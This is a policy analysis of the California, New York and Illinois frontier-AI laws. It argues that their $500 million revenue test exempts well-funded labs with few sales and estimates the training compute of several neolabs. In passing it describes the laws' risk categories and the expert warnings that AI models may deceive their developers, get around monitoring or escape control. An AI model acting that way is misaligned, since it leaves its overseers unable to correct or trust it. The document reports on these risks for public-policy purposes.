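# Capable AI developers that revenue-based coverage thresholds miss

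## What is a revenue test in a frontier AI law, and what depends on it?

A revenue test in a law uses a company's revenue to decide which duties it owes. California, New York and Illinois each use one in their laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose AI models. In all three states, a developer owes the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety plan and following it, only if it has trained a very large model and it and its related companies together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. But a company can raise billions of dollars from investors and train such a model long before it has many customers, and these laws then place it in a lighter tier.

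California was first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. Its effective date was January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) reached its present form in March 2026. Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in the first week of July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027.

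### Training compute and the 10^26 line

A developer trains an AI model by running a large amount of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The total amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single addition or multiplication on numbers that can have a fractional part.

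All three states set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, counting both integer and floating-point operations. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) describes this as 100 septillion computational steps. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need to run continuously for about 116 days to reach it.

According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person, which in law includes a company, who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much compute on it. A developer that intends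 to use that much compute is therefore covered when training starts, before the model is finished.

The compute count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one project into stages. But the list does not include compute that a different model used to produce training data. As a result, a distilled model, which is trained on the outputs of a stronger one, can fall well short of 10^26 even if the stronger model passed it.

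The wording is harder to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can run or change them. Suppose one company publishes a model above the compute threshold and a second company adjusts it with a small amount of compute. The adjusted model is arguably a frontier model, since the count includes the original training run, but the second company is arguably not a frontier developer, since California's definition depends on compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". The first company gets no exemption for publishing the weights. Doing so meets SB 53's definition of deployment, which is making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying.

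### The $500 million test

SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates" had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. New York and Illinois define both terms in almost the same words.

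A developer owes the heavier duties only if it passes both the compute test and the revenue test. A retailer with $50 billion in sales that trains a small model has no duties under the law. A laboratory that trains a model with 10^27 operations but sells nothing owes only the duties that apply to every frontier developer.

Joining two tests with OR widens coverage, because a developer needs to pass only one, while joining them with AND narrows it. Putting OR between compute and revenue would not be sensible, because the law would then cover every large company with a small model of its own. OR is useful inside one half of the rule. Under "compute AND (revenue OR spending)", a laboratory that passes the compute test, spends heavily and sells little would owe the heavier duties, but a developer below the 10^26 compute threshold would still owe none of them. Under "(compute OR capability) AND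 revenue", the law would cover a high-revenue company that trained a strong model with little compute, but not a low-revenue company that did the same. A legislature that wrote "compute AND revenue AND spending" would make the law narrower than it is now.

The definition counts revenue across the whole corporate group and does not limit it to AI sales, so a laboratory with no products of its own is a large frontier developer if it belongs to a group that sells $2 billion of groceries a year. An independent laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no sales is not one, because money raised by selling shares is not revenue in ordinary accounting. An investor's own revenue counts only if the investor controls the laboratory. The three statutes define neither "control" nor "gross revenues", so coverage could be disputed when one backer holds a large minority stake or has unusual rights over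 the company.

The laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer's duties lag behind its sales. A laboratory that makes its first sale in February 2027 and takes in $3 billion by December has no revenue for 2026, so it stays in the lighter tier until January 1, 2028. Likewise, a developer whose sales collapse keeps the heavier duties until the year ends. Companies often give the press annualized figures, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which can be much higher than the calendar-year total that the laws use.

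California's legislature chose the $500 million revenue threshold to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and it did not regard the threshold as permanent. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must aim to keep "large frontier developer" applying to "well-resourced frontier developers", and revenue is one way of measuring resources. It must also consider whether developers can tell in advance which tier they will fall in, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. The legislature also found that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that more legislation might then be necessary.

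In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick expects more developers to cross the compute threshold as computing improves and investment continues, and describes the law's yearly review as a guard against that kind of drift. If Orrick is right, the revenue test will determine whether the full duties apply to more developers each year, because those above the compute threshold owe these duties only if their revenue is also large enough.

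### What each tier owes

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The three statutes define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A critical safety incident is actual harm of that kind, death or injury from stolen model weights or a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

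The duties below come from SB 53, the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Duty | Who owes it | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report on releasing a model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
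| Report of a critical safety incident to the state | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Warning to an authority if an incident threatens life | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | Every frontier developer | Yes | Not in the act | Yes |
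| Published safety framework, with yearly review | Large only | From Jan 1, 2026 | From Jan 1, 2027 | From Jan 1, 2028 |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes, machine-readable |
| Summaries to the state of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel for staff concerns | Large only | Yes | Not in the act | Yes |
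| Disclosure statement filed with the state, and a share of its costs | Large only | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | Large only | No | No | Yearly, from Jan 1, 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | Large only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The basic transparency report only has to give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns the model's dangers. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold does not have to assess catastrophic risk, although it must not make misleading statements about that risk. If it never releases its model, it does not have to publish even the basic report, because the report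 is due only when a model is deployed.

For a laboratory without products, the largest difference between the tiers may be the rules on internal use. Large frontier developers must explain how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight, and must regularly send the state summaries of what they find. A laboratory that sells nothing but uses an equally capable model for its own research has neither duty. It must still report incidents, but some, such as a model deceiving its developer, are found only if someone checks for them.

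The revenue test also decides which developers a state can fine. In all three laws, the civil-penalty clause applies only to a "large frontier developer." Davis Polk's *New York Joins California in Regulating Development of Frontier AI Models* likewise describes New York's civil enforcement as reserved for that group. A developer with $400 million in sales and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must report a critical safety incident, but none of the three acts sets a fine for failing to do so. California's whistleblower rules are a partial exception, since an employee can sue any frontier developer for retaliation and recover attorney's fees. The acts leave duties under other laws in place, so a state might be able to seek a penalty under those laws.

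The heavier tier has limits too. The published framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's capability thresholds, mitigations, security for model weights, use of outside assessors and response to incidents. The developer chooses the thresholds and mitigations itself. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and asks developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A large developer that fails to comply with its published framework commits a violation, but the maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. A developer that the revenue test leaves out thus avoids public disclosure, regular reporting, commitments that the state can enforce and, in Illinois, an audit. None of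 the three laws requires a large developer to obtain a licence before it trains or releases a model.

### How New York and Illinois compare

New York's RAISE Act originally measured a developer's size by its spending on compute. It applied to developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. A laboratory with no sales that had spent $200 million on training compute, including more than $5 million on one model, would have been a large developer under the original act but is not one under the amended act.

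Hochul had objected in a memorandum that the bill placed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments left the core transparency rules largely intact and narrowed the group of large developers.

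New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so, while California allows 15 days from discovery. Large frontier developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, listing their owners and contacts. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by January 1, 2027, through a portal the state has already opened. The state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

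Illinois requires a similar filing and also a yearly audit, which neither of the other two states requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, see unredacted documents, and report whether the developer substantially complied. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the audit duty begins. Illinois also dropped the reference to intended compute from its definition of a frontier developer, so a company partway through its first very large training run has a stronger argument in Illinois than in California that the law does not yet apply to it.

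New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. From 2027 those lists should show which companies accept that they pass both tests. California publishes nothing comparable.

These differences do not affect the revenue tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and describes them as a de facto national compliance standard. This harmonization limits coverage, because a developer below the revenue threshold in one state is below it in all three.

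### Three ways to escape the heavier duties

A developer whose capable model meets the compute test is exempt from the heavier duties if its revenue is too low. It must still report incidents, keep its statements about catastrophic risk truthful, provide a basic report on each release and, outside New York, follow the whistleblower rules.

A company that reaches strong capability with fewer than 10^26 operations also has no obligations under these laws, whatever its revenue, because it does not count as a frontier developer. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models. The compute exemption is more complete than the one for low revenue, and changing the company-size test alone would not remove it.

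Even a developer that a law covers can be out of practical reach. None of the three definitions mentions nationality. New York's act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", and National Law Review adds that the location of a company's headquarters does not alone decide whether the act applies. The act can therefore cover a foreign developer whose model New Yorkers use. But state attorneys general enforce these laws through civil suits, which may achieve little against a company with no office, staff or assets in the United States. New York and Illinois also exclude government bodies from their definitions of a "person", so their laws may not cover a laboratory that a foreign state runs directly.

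The same developer can escape coverage in more than one way, and the remedies differ. A spending test could cover a laboratory that invests heavily but sells little. A lower compute threshold or a capability test could cover a developer that trains models with little compute. None of these tests would help a state enforce its law against a company it cannot reach. The following sections therefore treat the three cases separately.

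## Why do lawmakers test revenue, and what is the objection?

A legislature that wants to put its heaviest AI safety duties on large developers and spare small ones needs a measure of size. The fullest public case for using revenue comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so gains when laws exempt them. Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the firm, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, made it in May 2025, about seven weeks before lawmakers added a revenue test to California's bill.

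### The case for revenue

Lawmakers often tell a16z that they do not want to burden startups and ask how to exempt them. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) answer in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that a law cannot do this by measuring how a company builds its model, because small and large developers both spend heavily on building models.

A cost test is easier to apply to construction than to AI. A company that puts up an expensive building is probably large, and a regulator can easily see who paid for it. But several companies may pay for successive stages of one AI model. Suppose one company spends $40 million on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and publishes the result. A startup then spends $10 million refining it. The startup's model cost either $10 million or $50 million, depending on whose spending counts.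 If regulators add the two sums, a startup that builds on free models could come under rules meant for the company that made them.

Even one company's costs are hard to define. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90 percent of the true cost comes before the final training run, in data preparation, experiments and failed attempts. They give the example of a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by refining one of Meta's open models. They estimate that the final run probably cost under $1,000, but that the total would be close to $1 billion if it included all the related research at both companies. Whether a law with a $100 million cost test covered that model would depend on which costs the law counted.

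Compute tests have a different weakness because they become outdated as chips get faster. In the a16z conversation *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller calls any fixed number in a law "a time bomb". He estimates that the leading AI chips are about 1,000 times faster than those of ten years ago, so a training run that now needs a data center may one day fit on a hobbyist's computer.

A company earns revenue only after it has released a product and found buyers. Appenzeller and Perault therefore see revenue as a sign of market reach and of the means to pay lawyers, accountants and auditors. They also consider it easier to administer. A company already totals its sales every year, and nobody has to trace where its model came from. California uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer knows each January which tier it is in. This is harder for outsiders to determine,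 because private companies generally do not publish their accounts.

Much of the argument for testing revenue is about the cost of compliance. Appenzeller describes startups of seven people, most of them with doctorates in computer science, for whom writing an impact report would be a major interruption. When Perault raised the objection that a company with great power should carry great responsibility, Appenzeller replied that outside audits and similar processes would slow such a team massively, while Meta or Google can hire "an army of lawyers". His reply doesn't address how dangerous the small team's model might be. He also says that a couple of doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, enough to train a model that some people would call frontier, though a team with that much money can afford a lawyer.

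Both men concede that revenue tests can misclassify companies too. They mention a company with few employees that reached $500 million in annualized revenue after about 15 months and would soon fall in the same tier as Google and Microsoft. They suggest that lawmakers consider much higher cutoffs, such as the $100 billion that one Texas legislator proposed.

California, New York and Illinois followed only part of this advice. They kept the compute test that a16z dislikes and added revenue as a further condition.

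### How California arrived at $500 million

California first tried to combine compute with cost in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the most expensive models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote. He then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

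As of July 8, 2025, SB 53 had no revenue test and defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. In its analysis for a July 16 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a second condition of more than $100 million in annual gross revenue. The committee cited the expert group's view that compute works best as an "initial filter", and it wanted to avoid undue burdens on smaller startups. The $100 million figure came from a proposal for transparency rules that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had made that month.

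The expert group had cautioned against such tests, calling generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek had shown. It also warned that these thresholds could cover large companies in other industries that were only exploring AI. Requiring developers to meet both a revenue and a compute threshold mostly solves this second problem, since a bank that licenses someone else's model does not train one with 10^26 operations. However, it still leaves out small developers with risky models.

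Lawmakers raised the threshold to $500 million in early September. The September 11 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Others removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) also reported, in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, that the law was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Political bargaining explains the increase, but it is no reason to think that a developer with $600 million in sales is more dangerous than one with $400 million.

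The September amendments also extended the bill to some developers it had not covered. Under the July version, a developer above the compute threshold with $50 million in revenue would have owed nothing. It now owes the lighter duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. A developer with $300 million in revenue moved from the full duties to the lighter ones.

Some opponents objected to the revenue test itself. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, urged the legislature to focus on "model risk, not developer size", and they also cited DeepSeek. The merit of this argument does not depend on who makes it, though established companies do benefit when a law also binds their smaller rivals. Anthropic, which supported the bill, defended the exemption by arguing that smaller companies are "less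 likely to develop powerful models".

### The objection as an argument

The objection appears in a particularly clear form in Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from the weeks when the legislature was finishing the bill. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. The heavier duties exist to reduce catastrophic risk.
2. The risk from a model depends on what the model can do and how well its developer guards it.
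3. A developer's revenue determines neither of these.
4. Exempting developers with low revenue therefore leaves out some that pose the very risk the duties address, for a reason unrelated to that risk.

The newsletter objects that the exemption makes little sense given the legislature's stated aims: "A 10^26-FLOP model doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." Its writer thinks the risks are small and the law's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size, so the post does not call for stricter rules. The writer also accepts that there is a practical case for sparing newcomers. A reader who agrees with the objection could favor either extending the duties to every developer above the compute threshold or repealing them.

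The post also objects that any threshold can distort the market around it, because companies may avoid growing past it or large buyers may hand regulated work to exempt firms. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a similar worry that companies will structure themselves to stay under $500 million. This seems a minor problem here. The law counts affiliates' revenue together, so splitting a company in two does not help, and few companies would turn customers away to avoid publishing a safety framework and filing reports.

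California's legislators had at least two purposes, safety and protecting startups, which weakens the charge of inconsistency. On this view, the compute threshold identifies developers whose models may be dangerous, and the revenue threshold limits the duties to those that can afford them. Exempting developers that cannot afford the duties would then be a deliberate trade of some safety for more competition.

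That defense works only if companies with low revenue also have few resources, which is doubtful for companies that have passed the compute test. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the committee that the companies it covered were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models. If a laboratory with no sales had spent $200 million on training and had to pay $2 million a year to comply, the yearly cost would be 1 percent of its training spending. A laboratory that can buy that much compute can also hire people, which weakens a reply Appenzeller could make, that a small team is short of time and staff as well as money.

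The defense will become stronger if the price of compute keeps falling. Once 10^26 operations cost a few million dollars, some developers above that threshold really will be small, and a law without any size test would put the full duties on them. This is a reason to keep some measure of a developer's resources, but it does not show that revenue is the right measure.

### Which risks grow with sales?

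The step most open to challenge is that revenue has no bearing on danger. Some risks do increase as a product reaches more people.

Misuse is the clearest case. Suppose one user in ten million would seriously try to get a model's help with a weapon. A service with 500 million users would have about 50 such users, and a service with one million would probably have none. The developer of a widely used model therefore has more reason to watch for them.

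Revenue is only a rough guide to the number of users, though. A developer can earn $500 million a year from about 2.1 million subscribers paying $20 a month, or from 10,000 businesses paying $50,000 a year. It can also earn nothing from a free service or an open-weight model that millions of people use. Lawmakers who want to test market reach would do better to count users. But someone planning an attack may look for the model with the weakest safeguards, which need not be the most popular one.

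Dependence on a developer also grows with its market share. The committee noted that when hospitals and banks rely on a few models, a flaw in one can spread through a whole sector. This may be the best reason to tie duties to commercial success, but it fits these three laws poorly because an ordinary software fault that shut down hospital systems would fall outside their definition of catastrophic risk, however many customers the developer had.

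Other dangers arise before a developer sells anything. California's law defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). Of these, only deployment requires a third party to receive the model.

- **Theft of weights.** The file that contains a model's weights exists from the moment training ends. A thief who copies it can run the model without the developer's safeguards, whether or not the developer has ever had a customer.
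- **Internal use.** A laboratory may use its model to write code, run experiments or design the next model. The committee wrote that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment", and gave this as a reason for requiring reports on internal use.
- **Loss of control.** The expert group warned that sufficiently capable systems may behave deceptively and get around the mechanisms meant to oversee them. This could happen on a developer's own computers.

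The committee's point about internal use is hard to reconcile with the revenue test. If the worst risks can come before release, the state has at least as much reason to ask about a laboratory that never releases anything as about one that does, since all of its use is internal. But the duty to report on internal use applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

Revenue therefore has some relation to misuse, through the number of users, but very little to theft, internal use or loss of control. The exemption could still do little harm if developers with low revenue rarely built dangerous models, which is what Anthropic's defense amounts to. That is plausible for small companies in general, but the compute test has already excluded nearly all of them. The claim has to hold for the few that remain, each of which has trained or begun to train a model on a scale most companies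 cannot afford.

### Is the exemption provisional?

California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous. This comes close to accepting the principle behind the objection and disagreeing only about when these models will become dangerous. Out of Control advises companies that rely on the exemption to expect it to shrink or disappear once the political will exists.

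A provisional exemption works only if the state can tell when to end it, and the revenue test makes that harder. A developer in the lighter tier owes the state no risk assessments, and most of the critical safety incidents it must report involve death, injury or other serious harm that has already happened. Outside testers can examine a model once its developer releases it, but if a developer keeps its models internal, the legislature might get no warning before the first accident.

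The yearly review is meant to keep the definitions current. In the July version of the bill, the state's Attorney General would have updated them by binding regulation. The Attorney General could not have extended coverage to less well-resourced developers by regulation, but would have had to promptly send the legislature a proposal after finding that those developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The September amendments gave the job to the Department of Technology, which can only advise.

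The committee wrote that the department could go beyond compute and revenue and recommend criteria based on a model's capabilities. Because the law tells the department to aim at "well-resourced" developers, it could also propose counting money from investors. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which supports the law's limited scope, leaves open whether the department can persuade legislators to act. It also estimates that algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model in four years with one-eighth of the compute, so the compute test would also become outdated if legislators ignored the advice for long.

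It is unclear whether the department had delivered its first recommendations by late November 2026. By then a faster process had overtaken the review. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, Newsom signed an executive order on September 18, 2026 that convened experts to recommend stronger AI safety laws. The state's Government Operations Agency published their advice in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on November 16.

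That document proposes mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. It would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Press accounts differ on which companies the new duties would apply to. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by the Anadolu news agency, refers to major developers. Neither account makes clear whether the $500 million test would remain.

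*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out SB 53 (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. This adds to the objection, because a state that exempts a capable laboratory from risk assessments also gives up evidence about it. One of the report's contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the 2025 expert group and has since joined Anthropic, which has an interest in which companies the state covers.

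The legislature may have to decide soon. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported on November 26 that Newsom's administration had drafted a bill on large AI developers and wanted it passed before he left office. Legislators return on December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Heavier duties would strengthen both sides of the argument, since small companies would pay more to comply and any exemption would leave a larger gap. If the bill's limits on recursive self-improvement covered only large frontier developers as currently defined, a laboratory could use its models to build their successors without being subject to those limits, as long as it and its affiliates earned $500 million a year or less.

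## Which well-funded labs earn too little to be covered?

The revenue test is the sole reason a lab is exempt if the lab has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations but had revenue of $500 million or less in the previous year. Many labs earn that little despite having raised large sums from investors. Researchers who left big technology companies have founded a wave of independent labs, which the press calls neolabs. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites figures from The Economist showing that 29 neolabs founded over two years raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent of them had released a commercial product, so at least 19 had nothing on sale.

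A few labs hold much of this money. By the same figures, Safe Superintelligence has raised $8 billion and Thinking Machines Lab $2 billion. If the $23 billion includes both sums in full, the other 27 labs share about $13 billion, or a little under $500 million each on average. The most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so an average lab among them could pay for one such run only by spending most of its money. The objection to the revenue test therefore applies mainly to the few labs that have raised billions.

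### Three labs with billions in funding and few sales

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build a safe AI system more capable than people. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reported in July that the company had no product and had given no public demonstration in two years, yet was worth about $32 billion. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had just bought a stake after getting rare access to the lab's research. The two companies did not disclose the price, but The Economist put it at $5 billion and therefore put the lab's total funding at $8 billion. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave the total as $7 billion. Safe Superintelligence says Nvidia's money will let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia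 invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, sells Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes Inkling, the company's first model trained from scratch, which it released with open weights in July 2026. The company plans to earn money from Tinker, not from Inkling, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'*.

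Thinking Machines Lab's funding is unsettled. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. In November, the Russian business report *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) put the planned sum at $5 billion and added that a third of the team had left.

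Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Reflection AI in 2024 to build open models that compete with Chinese ones. It had raised about $130 million before it raised another $2 billion in October 2025, according to Observer's *This DeepSeek Rival Founded By DeepMind Alum Raises $2B, Hits $8B Valuation* (2025). A year later, Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) put the total at about $4.7 billion. The increase is close to the $2.5 billion that Reflection had discussed raising at a $25 billion valuation, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026), so that round has probably closed. Reflection released the weights of its first open model, Beam, on October 16, 2026 (Marshall, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*,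 2026).

| Lab, as of late 2026 | Money raised | Reported revenue | Compute deals | Models released | Evidence of a run above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $7 billion (Globes) or $8 billion (Singh) | None; no product as of July | Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, for a tenfold increase by mid-2027 | None as of August | None, and no published facts from which to estimate |
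| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion; talks on up to $5 billion more | No figure reported; sells Tinker | One gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems | Inkling (July 2026) | None; pre-training took roughly 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Reflection AI | About $4.7 billion | No figure reported | More than $7 billion with SpaceX and Nebius, through 2029 | Beam (October 2026) | None; pre-training took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 |

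Other neolabs may also have passed $1 billion, and any of these figures could change with the next funding round.

### Have any of them crossed the compute line?

The estimates in the last column use a standard rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Two of these operations are for computing the model's prediction and four are for working out how to correct it. Inkling and Beam are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the estimates count only these active parameters.

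Inkling has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, a ninth of the threshold. Beam has 23 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the same calculation gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

The laws also count reinforcement learning, which the rule of thumb leaves out. Reflection ran this stage for Beam on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). Beam would have reached 10^26 only if each chip had performed about 3.8 × 10^15 operations per second throughout. Nvidia rates chips of this generation at about 2.5 × 10^15 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training and about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic, and real workloads reach only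 part of the rated speed. Beam therefore almost certainly stayed under the threshold. To reach it, Inkling would have needed about eight times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, which seems unlikely, though outsiders cannot rule it out.

Thinking Machines also used other companies' open models, including Kimi 2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to generate some of Inkling's early post-training data. The compute behind those models does not count toward Inkling's total.

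On this evidence, the compute test already exempts Thinking Machines and Reflection for the models they have released, so repealing the revenue test would not have changed their duties for those models. Both companies belong with the developers that reach useful capability with less compute than the laws' coverage thresholds.

Safe Superintelligence is harder to place because it has published nothing from which to estimate its compute. Some signs suggest that it had not attempted a very large run by mid-2026. It had raised only about $3 billion before Nvidia's investment, and Sutskever argues that AI has moved from an era of scaling, in which developers improved models by adding data and chips, to an era of research that depends on new ideas. But he said when announcing the Nvidia deal that the lab now has research worth scaling up.

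The state laws would not settle whether such a lab exists. They require no transparency report on an unreleased model, and the New York and Illinois lists will leave out developers in the lighter tier. If Safe Superintelligence passed 10^26 operations next spring, it would not legally have to tell anyone unless it had a critical safety incident to report. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

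All three labs are buying enough compute to cross the line soon. CNA's *AI startup Reflection signs over $1 billion computing deal with Nebius* cites media reports that Reflection will pay SpaceX about $150 million a month through 2029. If a chip rents for $4 an hour, that pays for about 51,000 chips. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 23 days. The price and speed are assumptions, but even if it took three times as long, Reflection could cross the line in about 10 weeks.

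Mynavi News reports that Reflection has already started training Beam's successor. California counts intended compute, so if Reflection plans to use more than 10^26 operations on the successor, it is already a frontier developer there. In that case, the revenue test may be all that keeps it out of the more heavily regulated tier. Reflection has not announced how much compute it plans to use.

More companies will soon be in this position. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Large companies will train many of these, but as the count rises, it becomes less likely that every developer will have $500 million in sales.

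### How would today's leaders have fared?

Another way to judge the revenue test is to apply it to today's leading companies as they were when they trained their early models. The laws did not exist then, so this shows only what the same rules would have done.

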